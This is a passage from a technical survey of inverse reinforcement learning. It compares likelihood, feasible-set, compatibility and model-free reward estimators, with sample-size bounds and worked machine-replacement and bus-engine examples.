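Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, avoid the inner training loop. Each iteration of their algorithm has four steps:

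1. Compute the soft Q-values of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Set the new policy's action probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these Q-values.
3. Draw one expert trajectory and one trajectory from the new policy.
4. Move the reward parameters a small step in the direction that raises the reward of the first trajectory relative to the second.

The policy is never quite optimal for the current reward, so the gradient has some bias. But the policy improves at a geometric rate for a fixed reward, so it can stay close to optimal if the reward changes slowly. With K iterations and reward steps of order 1/√K, Zeng and colleagues prove that the average squared length of the gradient over the iterations shrinks like 1/√K. They assume that the reward is smooth in its parameters and that the states mix quickly under every policy.

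This result concerns the number of iterations K, not the number of demonstrations n. Zeng and colleagues define the likelihood as an expectation over the expert's trajectories, which treats the supply of demonstrations as unlimited. More iterations bring the parameters closer to a point where the gradient is zero, but they don't make up for having few demonstrations. That point is the global optimum for linear rewards, because the objective is then concave, but it may be only a local optimum for a neural network.

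Taking the expectation also obscures which of the two losses is being minimized. Gleave and Toyer note that the likelihood's gradient reduces to a difference in features only if the recorded transitions follow the true dynamics exactly, which they rarely do in a finite sample. On a fixed set of demonstrations with random outcomes, the algorithm's updates therefore follow the gradient of the min-max loss, although its name refers to maximum likelihood.

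Zeng and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated robots, with a single expert trajectory per task. With rewards that depend on states and actions, it scored 3,122 on a hopping robot and 4,984 on a four-legged one, compared with 3,593 and 5,926 for the expert. Behaviour cloning scored 20 and 760. They also learned a reward that depends only on the state and used it to train a disabled version of the four-legged robot. The disabled robot scored 188, which was higher than with any of the three other methods they tried, but it scored 320 when trained with the true reward.

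The 1/n bounds cannot explain a good result from one trajectory, because they count each demonstration as one observation, however long it is. Belomestny and colleagues instead model the demonstrations as a Markov chain, which raises the separate problem of measuring how much information the chain contains.

The min-max loss has a further computational advantage. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that any two learning algorithms can play the game against each other, one choosing rewards and the other policies. After K rounds, the empirical risk of the average of the chosen rewards exceeds the minimum by at most the sum of the two players' regrets, divided by K. A player's regret is how much worse it did than the best fixed choice in hindsight. For some classes of problems, known algorithms keep both regrets to order √K, so the optimisation error is of order 1/√K.

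### An open question

Under stochastic dynamics, the analyst must choose between a loss that is easy to minimise but affected by luck and one that filters out luck but may have false minima. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable in this setting, even for small tabular problems. They expect maximum likelihood to achieve the optimal rate in the well-specified case. A finite-sample proof would also have to control the curvature of the likelihood, which depends on the sample, unlike the curvature of the min-max loss.

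In the two-step machine problem, the log-odds of replacing are linear in the weights, so the negative log-likelihood is convex and an analyst should fit the weights by maximum likelihood. For harder problems, one option from classical statistics is to start from the min-max estimate and take one Newton step on the log-likelihood, using the Fisher information as the curvature. In a fixed, well-specified problem, this reaches the precision of maximum likelihood as n grows. But the first estimate must be close to the truth, and when luck dominates the data, that may take more demonstrations than the analyst has.

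## Estimating every reward that fits the demonstrations

Margin and likelihood methods return a single reward, so which of the equally well-fitting rewards an analyst gets depends on the algorithm. An analyst can instead estimate the whole feasible set and choose from it later, perhaps once the cost of replacement machines is known. Metelli and co-authors introduced this approach in 2021, and *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) works out how much data it needs when the expert is exactly optimal.

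### The set and its distance from an estimate

Metelli and colleagues use tasks of H steps without discounting. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may change from step to step. As before, a reward is feasible if no action has a higher Q-value than the expert's, and this must now hold in every state at every step. With the expert's policy π_E and the dynamics fixed, Q-values are linear in the reward, so each condition is a linear inequality. The solutions have the form already given for discounted tasks, a shaping term minus a penalty:

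$$r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\mathbb E[V_{h+1}(s')]-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf 1[\pi_E \text{ never takes } a \text{ in } s \text{ at step } h].$$

Any function V and any non-negative A produce a feasible reward, as long as it stays between −1 and 1.

An analyst who has only estimates of the dynamics and the policy gets an estimated set R̂ instead of the true set R. Metelli and colleagues measure the error by the Hausdorff distance,

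$$\max\Big\{\sup_{r\in R}\inf_{\hat r\in\hat R}d(r,\hat r),\ \sup_{\hat r\in\hat R}\inf_{r\in R}d(r,\hat r)\Big\},$$

where d is the largest difference between two rewards at any state, action and step. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two halves of a similar criterion to recall and precision. The first half is small if every reward that fits has a close relative in the estimate. The second half is small if the estimate contains nothing far from a reward that fits.

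### How errors in the dynamics and the policy enter

Take a feasible reward r and keep its V and A, but put the estimated dynamics and policy into the formula. The new reward is feasible for the estimated problem, and it differs from r by at most

$$\eta=\max_{s,a,h}\,(H-h+1)\Big(\big|\mathbf 1[\pi_E(a|s)=0]-\mathbf 1[\hat\pi_E(a|s)=0]\big|+\|p_h(\cdot|s,a)-\hat p_h(\cdot|s,a)\|_1\Big).$$

This reward may lie slightly outside the range from −1 to 1, so we divide it by 1 + η, which leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. The division moves the reward a little further from r, and the total difference is at most 2η/(1+η). The same argument works in the other direction, so the Hausdorff distance has the same bound.

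Suppose H = 10 and the analyst's only error is using a wear rate of 0.21 instead of 0.20. The two probabilities are each off by 0.01, so η = 0.2 and the distance is at most 0.33.

The only thing that matters about the expert's policy is which actions the expert ever takes. If the analyst misses one of these actions at the first step, η is at least 10 and the bound is at least 1.8, while the largest possible distance is 2. If the expert takes an action 1% of the time, the analyst needs 299 visits to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

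Mistakes by the expert do more damage. The soft-optimal engineer from earlier sometimes replaces good machines and sometimes keeps worn ones. An exactly optimal engineer would do this only if both actions were equally good in both states. Treating the engineer as exactly optimal therefore sets all the penalties to zero, and the only rewards that fit are shaped versions of zero, under which every policy is optimal. More data make this outcome more likely, because they contain more of the mistakes.

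The bound also requires rewards that can vary freely with the action and the step. Metelli and colleagues give counterexamples for three common restrictions: rewards that depend only on the state, rewards that are the same at every step, and rewards under which the expert's action wins by a margin β. Suppose the expert's action is slightly more likely than the alternative to reach the better of two states. An estimation error can reverse this comparison. A state-only reward must then rank the two states the other way round, so the distance between the true and estimated reward sets is at least 1, however small the error. If a margin is required, the estimated set can be empty. This is consistent with the 1/β² factor in Komanduru and Honorio's sample sizes for state-only rewards.

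### Nine million queries to a simulator

Metelli and colleagues assume a simulator that the analyst can query at any state, action and step. Each query returns one random next state and the action the expert would take in the queried state. For the machine, the analyst could start with a worn machine at step 3, keep it, and see its condition at step 4. Ordinary demonstrations don't let the analyst choose the state or action.

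For S states and A actions, they prove that any method that brings the Hausdorff distance below ε with probability at least 1 − δ needs, on some problem, an expected number of queries of order

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big).$$

This holds even if the method already knows the expert's policy.

One factor of H, multiplied by S and A, gives the number of combinations of state, action and step. The analyst has to sample each combination separately because the dynamics may differ at every step. The remaining H²/ε² arises because an error in the transition probabilities is multiplied by later values of up to about H. The probabilities therefore have to be accurate to about ε/H, and halving an error takes four times the data. If the dynamics are the same at every step, the analyst can pool data across steps, which removes one factor of H.

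The two terms in brackets come from two kinds of hard problem. In the first, every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except for one hidden action that is slightly more likely to lead to the good state. A feasible reward has to penalise that action enough to keep the expert's choice optimal, so the analyst must find it, and finding it with high confidence takes a number of queries proportional to log(1/δ). In the second, each action the expert avoids shifts the probabilities of about S next states in a hidden pattern. There are exponentially many patterns, and by Fano's inequality, identifying the right one takes a number of queries proportional to S. The analyst needs this much detail because the Hausdorff distance depends on the worst reward in the set, so the estimate has to be accurate for every V at once. For a single known V, the analyst would only have to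 estimate its average over next states, which doesn't require the factor of S.

A simple algorithm matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. It queries every combination once per round, updates the estimated probabilities, and stops when a confidence bound on the error is below ε everywhere.

With H = 10, S = 20, A = 5, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the expression is about 9.2 million before constants. These are simulator queries, not demonstrations. An ε of 0.5 is also coarse, because a reward that is off by ε everywhere can lead a planner to a policy that loses up to 2Hε = 10, and returns range only from −10 to 10. Reducing that loss to 1 would take ε = 0.05 and about 920 million queries.

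The constants leave a wide gap between the necessary and sufficient numbers of queries. The lower bound requires H ≥ 12 and δ ≤ 1/32. At H = 12 and δ = 0.03, it is about 3,900 queries, roughly three per combination, while the algorithm's stopping rule would need about 2.8 billion. The theory establishes how the number of queries grows with each quantity, but it is little help in deciding how many to plan for.

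### Exploring without a simulator

Few analysts can start the environment in any state they like. Lindner and colleagues consider a learner that begins every episode (one run of H steps) in the same state and can reach other states only by taking actions. It can ask the expert for advice during the episode.

They illustrate the problem with four paths that lead to different objects, including a treasure and a carrot. The expert might like the treasure best but recommend the path to the carrot because the treasure is very hard to reach. A learner that doesn't know how hard each path is can't infer from the recommendation which object the expert likes best.

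The AceIRL algorithm keeps an upper bound on the error of the recovered reward at every state, action and step. The bound shrinks like one over the square root of the number of visits. In each round, AceIRL plans a policy that leads to states and actions where the uncertainty is still large, follows it for a batch of episodes and updates the bounds. The full version also predicts how much the next batch will reduce the uncertainty, and ignores policies that can no longer be optimal. In simulations, AceIRL did significantly better than more naive exploration.

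AceIRL needs on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples in the worst case, and fewer when the best actions are clearly better than the others. Here ε measures the loss in return from the starting state, so the learner doesn't have to study states it can hardly reach. The bound has two extra factors of H because a return adds up H rewards. According to Metelli and colleagues, the factor of S is missing because the analysis compares the sets through one reference pair of rewards, which is an easier problem than covering the worst pair.

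### Recorded data and pessimism

Often the analyst has only a fixed set of logs. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) gives the first guarantee for this setting. It assumes that someone, perhaps the expert, has operated the machine for independent episodes, and that each record also includes the expert's action in the recorded state.

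They treat the formula for feasible rewards as a map from each pair (V, A) to a reward, and estimate the map instead of the set. Their algorithm puts the estimated dynamics and policy into the formula and subtracts a penalty b_h(s,a). The penalty shrinks as the number of records of an action grows, and is of order H for an action that never appears. With high probability, the penalty is large enough that the estimated reward r̂ never exceeds the true reward r for the same V and A.

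This pessimism protects a planner. Let J(π;r) be the return of policy π under reward r, and let π̂ be the best policy for r̂. Then

$$J(\hat\pi;r)\;\ge\;J(\hat\pi;\hat r)\;\ge\;J(\pi_E;\hat r)\;\ge\;J(\pi_E;r)-\varepsilon.$$

The first step holds because r̂ never exceeds r, and the second because π̂ is optimal for r̂. The third requires r̂ to be accurate only along the expert's path. Since the expert is optimal for r, the planner loses at most ε. Without the penalty, r̂ could overestimate the reward in a rarely recorded region and lead the planner there.

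The logs must cover what the expert does. Zhao and colleagues measure coverage by

$$C^\star=\frac1{HS}\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{d^{E}_h(s,a)}{d^{b}_h(s,a)},$$

where d^E and d^b are the probabilities that the expert and the recorded operator reach state s and take action a at step h. If a deterministic expert produced the logs, C* is at most 1. If the operator never does something that the expert does, it is infinite.

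Zhao and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs on the order of H³SC* log 𝒩/ε² episodes to be accurate along the expert's path. The covering number 𝒩 counts the value functions under consideration, and its logarithm is at most about S. For H = 10, S = 20, ε = 0.5 and C* = 1, the bound is 1.6 million episodes, ignoring constant factors. It falls to about 370,000 if the analyst considers only a hundred candidate pairs (V, A).

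Zhao and colleagues also argue that Lindner and colleagues' criterion does not properly account for the estimated dynamics. They construct pairs of problems that are at distance 0 under that criterion but distance 1 under their own.

When the logs contain only the expert's behaviour, pessimism makes the guarantee true but not very useful. Every action the expert avoids gets a penalty of order H, so the planner mostly repeats the expert, as behaviour cloning would.

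### What logs can and cannot certify

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prove that even infinitely many logs don't determine the feasible set if the recorded operator never tries some actions. They replace it with two sets that can be learned from logs. The smaller set contains the rewards that fit under all dynamics consistent with the logs, and the larger contains those that fit under at least one. The feasible set lies between them, and no tighter pair can be learned.

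In the discounted machine example, the engineer keeps good machines and replaces worn ones, so the logs have no data on what happens to a worn machine that stays in service. The illustrative reward from the background section, under which a good machine earns 1 and a replacement costs 1, fits the demonstrations if worn machines stay worn. But if they recovered by themselves more than 34% of the time, keeping them would be better than replacing them. The reward is therefore in the larger set but not in the smaller one, even though it is the true reward.

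This is an instance of a general result that Lazzati and colleagues call a bitter lesson. When the logs come only from a deterministic expert, every reward in the smaller set gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any other action in that state. We can therefore never use such logs to certify a reward under which the expert gives up immediate reward to gain more later.

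A small experiment can fix this. If the analyst keeps eight worn machines running for a step and all of them stay worn, the analyst can rule out a recovery rate above 34% with 95% confidence. The illustrative reward then passes, assuming the wear rate and the outcome of replacing a worn machine are already known from the logs. The analyst does not need to test the untried action of replacing a good machine, because even its best possible outcome is worth less than keeping the machine.

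Their algorithm PIRLO does this kind of check systematically by computing the highest and lowest Q-value of each action over all dynamics in a confidence region around the estimate. If the lowest value of the expert's action is above the highest value of every other action, the reward fits. If its highest value is below the lowest value of some other action, the reward doesn't fit. Both conclusions hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and all other rewards remain undecided. The number of expert demonstrations needed doesn't depend on ε, because they only have to show every state the expert visits. The accuracy ε depends on the number of logs from the other operator, and determining with confidence whether a reward fits adds a term of order H⁶ to the number required.

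### One exception in a million states

All these sample sizes grow with the number of states, S. Reinforcement learning often avoids this by assuming a linear Markov decision process, in which rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in d known features. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that even under this assumption, any method for estimating the feasible set needs a number of expert queries proportional to S. This dependence on S comes entirely from having to learn the expert's policy. If the analyst already knows the policy, about H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes are enough.

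*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) gives a short proof that is easy to restate for machines. Suppose an engineer decides once whether to keep or replace a machine, which may be any of S types. Keeping it earns θ and replacing it earns 0, whatever its type. If the engineer keeps every type, every θ from 0 to 1 fits. If the engineer replaces just one type and keeps the rest, θ must be 0, because the same θ has to make both keeping and replacing optimal. An analyst who has left even one type unchecked can't tell which of these two sets of θ is the right one.

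This is due as much to the definition as to the difficulty of the task. If there are a million equally common types, an engineer who makes one exception is nearly optimal for θ = 1, but the feasible set excludes that reward.

### From membership to a degree of fit

Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace membership with a number,

$$\overline{\mathcal C}(r)=\max_\pi J(\pi;r)-J(\pi_E;r),$$

the return that the expert would lose if r were the true reward. They call it (non)compatibility, since zero means a perfect fit. For the engineer with one exception among a million types, θ = 1 scores one millionth. In the usual machine example, a reward under which a replacement costs 3.3 times what a good machine earns per step scores 0.13, and one with a cost of 5 scores 2.72. The feasible set rejects both.

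Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, classifies one candidate reward at a time as compatible or not, using a threshold the analyst chooses. To estimate the first term, it explores the environment before seeing any candidate and then plans with the estimated dynamics. It estimates the second term by averaging the candidate's return over the demonstrations. If the estimated score is within ε of its true value, raising the threshold by ε avoids false rejections, and lowering it by ε avoids false acceptances.

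This method's demonstrations are counted separately. For M candidates with rewards between 0 and 1, the union-bound calculation from the background section gives 2H² log(4M/δ)/ε². With H = 10, ε = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and M = 100, that is about 7,200 demonstrations. The same argument gives about 560,000 for covering every possible reward with 20 states and 5 actions.

To cover all rewards, the analyst needs on the order of H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² exploration episodes, and Lazzati and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. Exploring an environment well enough to plan for any reward revealed later takes the same order of episodes. In a linear Markov decision process, the numbers of demonstrations and exploration episodes needed don't depend on S. The framework extends, at the same rates, to experts whose suboptimality is known to lie within a given range. When no exploration is possible, Lazzati and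 colleagues compute the best and worst score over all dynamics consistent with the logs.

Candidate rewards need a common scale before an analyst compares their scores, because dividing a reward by 100 also divides its score by 100, and the zero reward scores zero. Planning with a low-scoring reward can also produce a poor policy. Under the replacement cost of 3.3, the engineer's policy is almost optimal, but the best policy is never to replace anything. If the true cost is 1, never replacing anything earns 3.57 instead of 6.95.

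### Choosing a guarantee

| Method | Access | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues | simulator | every recovered reward is within ε of some reward that fits |
| Lindner and colleagues | exploration, expert advice | for each recovered reward, some reward that fits under which its best policy loses little |
| Zhao and colleagues | logs that cover the expert | planning loses at most ε if the chosen V and A are right |
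| Lazzati and colleagues, PIRLO | logs | accepted rewards make the expert exactly optimal, with high probability |
| Lazzati and colleagues, CATY-IRL | demonstrations, exploration | how much the expert would lose under a given reward |

The word "some" in the first two rows means that a recovered reward may be close to a reward that fits the demonstrations and still be far from the engineer's. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee is the most useful for planning in the expert's own environment, but it requires the analyst to supply V and A, a choice this approach was meant to postpone. PIRLO suits an analyst who already has a candidate reward, such as a cost model from the accounts department, and wants to know whether it is inconsistent with the logs. If the candidate is only a rough approximation, PIRLO may reject it for a trivial misfit, so the compatibility score is more informative.

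## Estimating a reward from recorded data without a model of the environment

Economists have estimated rewards from fixed records of decisions since the 1980s. Their dynamic discrete choice model with Gumbel shocks gives the same choice probabilities as a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1. Kang and colleagues prove this from a property of the Gumbel distribution. If each action's total value, including its shock, is a Gumbel variable centred on Q(s,a), the largest total is also Gumbel, centred on log Σ exp Q(s,a), which is the soft value V(s). The probability that action a has the largest total is exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Any estimator developed for one model therefore works for the other.

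### Bus engines

The standard test problem comes from John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, a maintenance manager who decided when to replace bus engines. Kang and colleagues simulate a version with 20 mileage levels and a discount factor of 0.95. Running a bus for one period costs an amount equal to its mileage level, and the mileage then rises by one to four levels. A new engine costs 5 and resets the mileage to 1.

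Rust's method has two nested loops. The outer loop sets values for the two costs. The inner loop solves the Bellman equation for those costs, which gives a probability for every recorded decision. The outer loop then adjusts the costs to raise the likelihood. This is maximum likelihood with known dynamics, and it requires solving a complete planning problem for every candidate reward.

In 1993, Hotz and Miller introduced a method that avoids the inner loop. In a soft-optimal policy, the log-odds of two actions equal the difference between their Q-values, so the analyst can estimate these differences from the observed choices. The method first estimates the choice and transition probabilities, then computes the reward from them.

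In the two-state machine example, the engineer replaces 10% of good machines and 80% of worn ones, and we set the reward for replacing to zero. Replacing a good machine yields another good one, so V(good) = −log 0.1 + 0.9 V(good), which gives V(good) = 23.0. Replacing a worn machine also yields a good one, so V(worn) = −log 0.8 + 0.9 × 23.0 = 20.9. The rewards for keeping are then 2.57 for a good machine and 0.49 for a worn one, as in the earlier table, and only the first depends on the wear rate.

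Both methods work poorly when the state has many variables. Ten additional variables with 20 values each would multiply the number of states by about 10 trillion, too many for a table of values or transition probabilities. The inversion also requires an accurate estimate of each choice probability. If the logs contain 40 good machines and the engineer happens to replace two of them instead of four, the estimate rises from 2.57 to 3.44. If the engineer replaces none, the logarithm is infinite.

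### A loss without transition probabilities

Kang and colleagues fit the Q-function directly, for example with a neural network. They minimise

$$\mathbb E\Big[-\log\pi_Q(a|s)+\mathbf 1[a=a_s]\big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V_Q(s')]-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

where π_Q and V_Q are the soft-optimal policy and value computed from Q, and a_s is the anchor action, whose reward the analyst knows. The first term is the negative log-likelihood. It determines the differences between the Q-values in each state but not their level. The second term is the squared Bellman error of the anchor action, and it determines the level. With unlimited data, the minimiser is the true Q-function in every state the expert reaches. The rewards of the other actions follow from r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)].

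Behaviour cloning uses only the first term, so Kang and colleagues conclude that imitation is strictly easier than recovering the reward.

The loss contains an average over next states, but each record shows only one. The obvious substitute is to put the recorded V(s′) in place of the average and square the result. This is biased, because

$$\mathbb E\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q)^2\big]=\big(r+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]-Q\big)^2+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(V(s')\big).$$

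The variance doesn't shrink with more data. Minimising the left-hand side therefore rewards the fit for making the possible next states look equally valuable.

The bias can be severe. Suppose keeping the machine is the anchor action, with a reward of zero. The true values are then 10.7 for a good machine and 16.1 for a worn one. At these values the Bellman error is zero, but the naive squared error for keeping a good machine averages 3.74. If we hold the choice probabilities at their true values and minimise the naive error, we get values of 2.0 and 2.2, and the implied reward for replacing a worn machine is 0.13 instead of 6.22. This problem disappears if replacing is the anchor, because the next state is certain. An analyst choosing among credible anchors should prefer one with a predictable outcome.

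Kang and colleagues remove the bias by estimating the variance and subtracting it. They introduce a second function ζ(s,a) and add an inner maximisation to the anchor term:

$$\max_\zeta\;\mathbb E\big[(r+\gamma V_Q(s')-Q)^2-\gamma^2\,(V_Q(s')-\zeta(s,a))^2\big].$$

The best ζ(s,a) is the average of V_Q(s′) given s and a, so the subtracted term equals the variance. The analyst can estimate ζ by ordinary regression of V_Q(s′) on s and a, without modeling the whole distribution of next states. The algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates between a gradient step on ζ and one on Q.

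### What the convergence guarantee requires

The loss is not convex in the parameters of Q, so gradient descent could stop at a poor solution. Kang and colleagues rule this out by proving that the loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which means that its squared slope is at least a constant multiple of its excess over the minimum. The loss can therefore be flat only at its minimum. They prove the condition for both terms of the loss and separately for their sum, since a sum of two functions that satisfy the condition may not satisfy it.

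If the class of functions also contains the true Q, the root-mean-square error in Q, weighted by the expert's visits, has a statistical part and an optimisation part. The statistical part is of order N^(−1/2), where N is the number of recorded transitions, so halving it takes four times the data. The optimisation part is at best of order T^(−1/4), where T is the number of gradient steps, so halving it takes at least sixteen times as many steps. The result also relies on a bound that guarantees a small error in Q when the excess loss is small.

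The proof assumes that the parameters can adjust the network's outputs independently at all the recorded points, which requires at least as many parameters as distinct points. This is a mild requirement when the same few mileages recur thousands of times, but a problem when every recorded state is different. A ζ that can match any set of values will then reproduce each V(s′) exactly, so the subtracted term will be zero, leaving the naive biased loss. A smaller regression, or one fitted on separate trajectories, avoids this, but the theorem may not cover it.

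### Errors in the recovered rewards

Kang and colleagues compare methods by the average percentage error of the recovered reward over the expert's state-action pairs. In the table, Rust's method uses the true transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the reward. Geng and co-authors' grouping method plans over clusters of similar states.

| Trajectories of 100 periods | Rust | GLADIUS | Grouped states | Behaviour cloning |
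|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62% | 3.44% | 4.92% | 80.6% |
| 500 | 0.90% | 0.55% | 3.13% | 71.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.71% | 0.52% | 1.55% | 72.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.40% | 0.12% | ran out of memory | 46.5% |

It is surprising that GLADIUS, which uses a neural network, beats Rust's method, which is given the dynamics and the form of the reward. With 50 trajectories, the anchor probably explains the result. In the run that Kang and colleagues print in full, GLADIUS estimates the replacement cost to within 0.002 of the true value at every mileage, as expected if replacement was the anchor and its cost was an input. Replacements make up 44% of the test decisions. GLADIUS does worse on the rest, where its average error works out at 6.2%, against 3.5% for Rust's method. In the printed run with 1,000 trajectories, GLADIUS is more accurate on the non-replacement decisions too, with an average error of about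 0.5% against 1.2%.

The average also hides errors at high mileages, which engines rarely reach because the expert usually replaces them first. In the run with 50 trajectories, the test data contain no decision to keep the old engine at mileage 10. GLADIUS estimates the reward for keeping it at −13.7, while the true value is −10. Rust's method estimates −9.7, because it assumes the correct linear form, which extrapolates well.

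The second experiment adds variables that affect neither the reward nor the mileage, without telling the algorithm that they are irrelevant. With 1,000 trajectories, the error of GLADIUS rises from 1.2% with two extra variables to 6.1% with 20 and 11.4% with 100. The grouping method has errors of 1.8% with two and 2.8% with five, and Kang and colleagues report no results for it with more than five. This is good evidence that GLADIUS can ignore irrelevant variables, but weaker evidence that it can estimate rewards that depend on a hundred variables. The convergence theorem doesn't cover the case with 100 extra variables, since the 80,000 training transitions with distinct states far outnumber the parameters of a network with two hidden layers of ten units.

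### Fitting a transition model first

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, keep the transition model and try to limit the effect of its errors. They use the expert's trajectories and a pool of transitions that can come from anyone. They estimate the dynamics from the pool, along with a penalty U(s,a) that lowers the reward where the estimate is uncertain. They then look for the reward r that makes the expert's actions most likely under the soft-optimal policy for r + U in the estimated dynamics.

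In practice they maximise a surrogate, the expert's expected return minus the soft value of the starting state. Apart from its sign, this is the min-max loss from the section on likelihood, with estimated dynamics. With the true dynamics, the two losses agree on average because luck averages zero. With estimated dynamics it doesn't, and the gap between the likelihood and the surrogate is

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_{s'}V(s')\big(\hat P(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a)\big)\Big].$$

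The expectation covers only the state-action pairs the expert visits, so errors in the transition model elsewhere don't affect the gap. The number of transitions that suffices for a gap of ε grows like |Ω||S_E| log|Ω|/ε², where Ω is the set of pairs the expert visits and S_E is the set of states it visits. Restricting the bound to these pairs saves less data than it seems to, because a soft-optimal expert takes every action with positive probability, so Ω formally includes every pair reachable from the start.

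The policy depends only on r + U, the sum of the reward and the penalty, so a completely flexible r can cancel U and fit exactly as well as it would without the penalty. The recovered reward is then too high where the model is uncertain. The penalty can protect the fit only if the form of the reward prevents this cancellation.

Like the 2022 algorithm described in the section on likelihood, Zeng and colleagues' method is guaranteed to find a global optimum only for linear rewards. They tested it on simulated robots with neural-network rewards. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the learned policy scored 7,641 when the pool came from a mediocre policy and 11,231 when it also contained expert behaviour. The expert scored 12,175 and behaviour cloning 4,472. On a hopping robot with the mediocre pool, cloning did better, scoring 2,801 against 2,453. These scores measure the policy and not the reward,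 so they can't be compared with the percentages above. When Kang and colleagues ran the method on the bus problem, its errors were within 0.3 percentage points of those of Rust's method. However, they supplied the true transition probabilities, so the comparison doesn't test the method's main weakness.

### A confidence interval for one number

An analyst often needs a single number from the reward, such as how much better one maintenance policy is than another. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* gives a confidence interval for such a number without assuming a parametric form for the reward. The method starts from reward A of the earlier examples, the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. This reward differs from the true one only by shaping, so it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies under the expert's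 dynamics and discount factor.

Plugging an estimated policy into the formula is not enough to get a valid confidence interval. Flexible estimators smooth their predictions to reduce noise, and smoothing introduces a bias that typically shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. The sampling error of an average shrinks like 1/√n, so with enough data the bias dominates and the usual interval narrows around the wrong value.

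A single decision shows the repair. Suppose we want the value of replacing a good machine once, which under reward A is log 0.1 = −2.303. A smooth model has borrowed from the worn machines and puts the probability at 0.12, so the plug-in estimate is −2.120. We now compare the model with the recorded actions and add the average of

$$\frac{\mathbf 1[\text{the engineer replaced}]}{0.12}-1.$$

In a large sample this average is 0.10/0.12 − 1 = −0.167, which gives a corrected estimate of −2.287 and reduces the error from 0.18 to 0.016. If the model's estimate had been 0.15, the error would have fallen from 0.41 to 0.07. The remaining error is roughly proportional to the square of the original error, so a mediocre first estimate is good enough.

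For the value of a policy π over many steps, the correction averages the following quantity over all recorded steps:

$$\hat\rho(s)\Big[\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\hat\pi_E(a|s)}-1\Big]+\hat\rho(s)\,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\hat\pi_E(a|s)}\Big[\log\hat\pi_E(a|s)+\gamma\hat V(s')-\hat Q(s,a)\Big].$$

Here π̂_E is the estimated expert policy, Q̂ and V̂ are the estimated values of π, and ρ̂(s) measures how often π would visit state s compared with the logs. The first part corrects errors in the estimated policy, as in the single-decision case. The second corrects errors in the estimated values by comparing them with the recorded next states, so this estimator doesn't need explicit transition probabilities either.

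The analyst fits the estimates on one set of trajectories and computes the correction on another, then swaps the sets. The corrected estimate is approximately normal if the error in log π̂_E shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) and certain products of errors shrink faster than n^(−1/2). No regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples under the same assumptions, which include that the expert takes every action with at least some fixed positive probability. When the expert takes an action very rarely, the ratio π/π̂_E is very large, and a few records can dominate the result.

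In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the plug-in estimate of a fixed policy's value had a bias of 0.082, and the correction reduced it to 0.014. The plug-in estimate's standard deviation was 0.048, so a nominal 95% interval around it would contain the true value about 60% of the time. The corrected intervals contained the true value in 97% of runs. For a policy that reoptimises after losing an action, they contained it 90% of the time with 2,500 trajectories and 94% with 10,000.

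The same work reanalyses 731 episodes of illness among employed Americans in 1987, each with daily choices about going to work and seeing a doctor. With a discount factor of 0.95, barring patients from seeing a doctor in the first three days would reduce the expected discounted number of visits by 0.225 (95% interval 0.197 to 0.253). The estimated value would rise by 0.38, but this is not a gain in welfare, because the value counts only r and leaves out the shocks. Patients who choose freely already maximise the sum of the two, so under the model, removing an option can only lower that sum.

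The intervals also assume that the discount factor is known. On the first day of illness, the estimated reward for staying at home rather than working, without seeing a doctor in either case, is 0.18 at a discount factor of 0.90, with an interval that includes zero. At a discount factor of 0.99, it is 0.86, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.37. An analyst who is unsure of the discount factor should report results for several values.

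### Matching the method to the logs

For a machine with a few dozen states, there is little reason to avoid a transition model, because transitions are easy to count and Rust's nested fit uses all the information in the likelihood. Hotz and Miller's inversion is faster and works best when the logs contain many decisions in every state and when some action, such as replacement, resets the process.

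Kang and colleagues' method is the better choice for sensor readings from a hundred components, provided that the analyst has a credible anchor and trusts the estimates only where the data contain many of the engineer's decisions. Zeng and colleagues' approach suits a plant with few expert demonstrations but a large archive from other operators, if the archive covers what the expert does. The debiased estimator suits a single comparison of two policies using several thousand independent trajectories, and it is the only one of these methods with a confidence interval that allows for a flexible reward.

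Avoiding a transition model helps less when the question is about a new environment. Kang and colleagues note that predicting the effect of changed dynamics requires a model of those dynamics anyway. If the machines are about to wear out faster, the analyst will have to estimate the old wear rate, decide on the new one and plan again. An analyst who only wants to copy the engineer doesn't need to estimate a reward. On three small control tasks, Kang and colleagues found that behaviour cloning did about as well as GLADIUS or slightly better in most cases. Behaviour cloning is also much simpler to run.

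## Counting independent observations when behaviour is sequential

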